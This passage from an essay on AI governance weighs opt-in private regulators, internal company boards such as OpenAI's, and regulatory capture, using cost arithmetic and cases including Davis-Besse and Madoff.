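Suppose a lenient body saves a developer $20 million a year compared with a strict one, and losing the protection would cost the developer $500 million. The expected penalty outweighs the saving if the lenient body has more than a 4 percent chance of losing its licence each year. But if most of the leading developers have joined that body, the commission may hesitate to remove the whole industry's protection at once. If this reduces the chance to 2 percent, the expected loss is $10 million a year, which is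 less than the developer saves by joining the lenient body. The penalty may therefore deter developers least when most of them have already chosen a lenient body.

Thomas raises the opposite difficulty, that a body with only a few members, such as one for a specialised kind of AI, would create little of the peer pressure that the penalty depends on. Thomas also objects that voluntary schemes cannot stop competition from driving developers to spend too little on safety, since a developer can stay out. Ball sees the choice of whether to join as an advantage, because it would show whether developers prefer private oversight to the risk of lawsuits.

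The opt-in scheme may face less constitutional trouble than the other two. A private body that withdraws a certificate takes away a benefit the developer asked for, which is less like policing than searching the developer's offices or fining it would be. Hadfield and Clark's regulators would also work under contracts, but the law would force developers to sign them. The Fifth Circuit ruled against the racing authority's enforcement powers even though racehorse owners had likewise been required to agree to its rules.

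### Boards and trusts inside developers

Developers also have internal checks, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, the non-profit foundation that controls OpenAI and the board committees promised in the Joint Commitment. Such bodies can learn of a danger long before outsiders do, but they may be unable to use their legal power over managers when staff and investors side with management. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave and investors pressed for his return. Within five days he was chief executive again and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him had left. The episode does not show whether the board was right.

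### Regulators are agents too

Each of these proposals needs a public body to supervise the private one, and that public body is also an agent with its own interests. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, for instance to keep out competitors. Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees, rarely requires bribes. Hadfield and Clark mention campaign donations, lobbying, shared professional networks and regulators' dependence on information from the industry as other causes.

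Leading AI developers could use an industry body to write rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow. Thomas is not very worried about this, because training the most advanced models already costs billions of dollars, so following the rules adds little to the cost of entering the market. That argument is weaker for smaller companies if the rules are later extended to cheaper models.

An agency can also suspect a danger and act too slowly. In late 2001 the NRC's staff suspected that the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio had dangerous cracks and wanted it shut down by the end of the year. The agency let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had delayed largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. INPO's evaluations had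 not prevented the problem either.

The SEC also failed to catch Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with later investors' money. The SEC's own inspector general found that the agency received six substantial complaints between 1992 and 2008 but never investigated them competently. FINRA and its predecessor, which oversaw Madoff's brokerage, missed the fraud too. It came to light only after Madoff confessed to family members. Thomas notes that FINRA then created an office for whistleblowers.

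Officials can also be too cautious, since the public is more likely to blame them for an accident than for delaying a useful product. Hadfield and Clark warn that after a serious accident, legislators may start dictating technical details they had left to private regulators.

The economist Harold Demsetz (1969) criticised what he called the "nirvana" approach, which compares a flawed real institution with an ideal one. In the earlier example of a safety test that mostly benefits other people, a developer left to itself tests for one week instead of three, at a cost to society of $3 million per model. A perfect regulator would prevent the whole loss at no expense, but a real one might enforce the three-week rule for only half of all models. That would save an average of $1.5 million per model, so the regulator would be worth having only if it cost less than that to run. If it enforced the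 rule for 90 percent of models, the limit would rise to $2.7 million per model.
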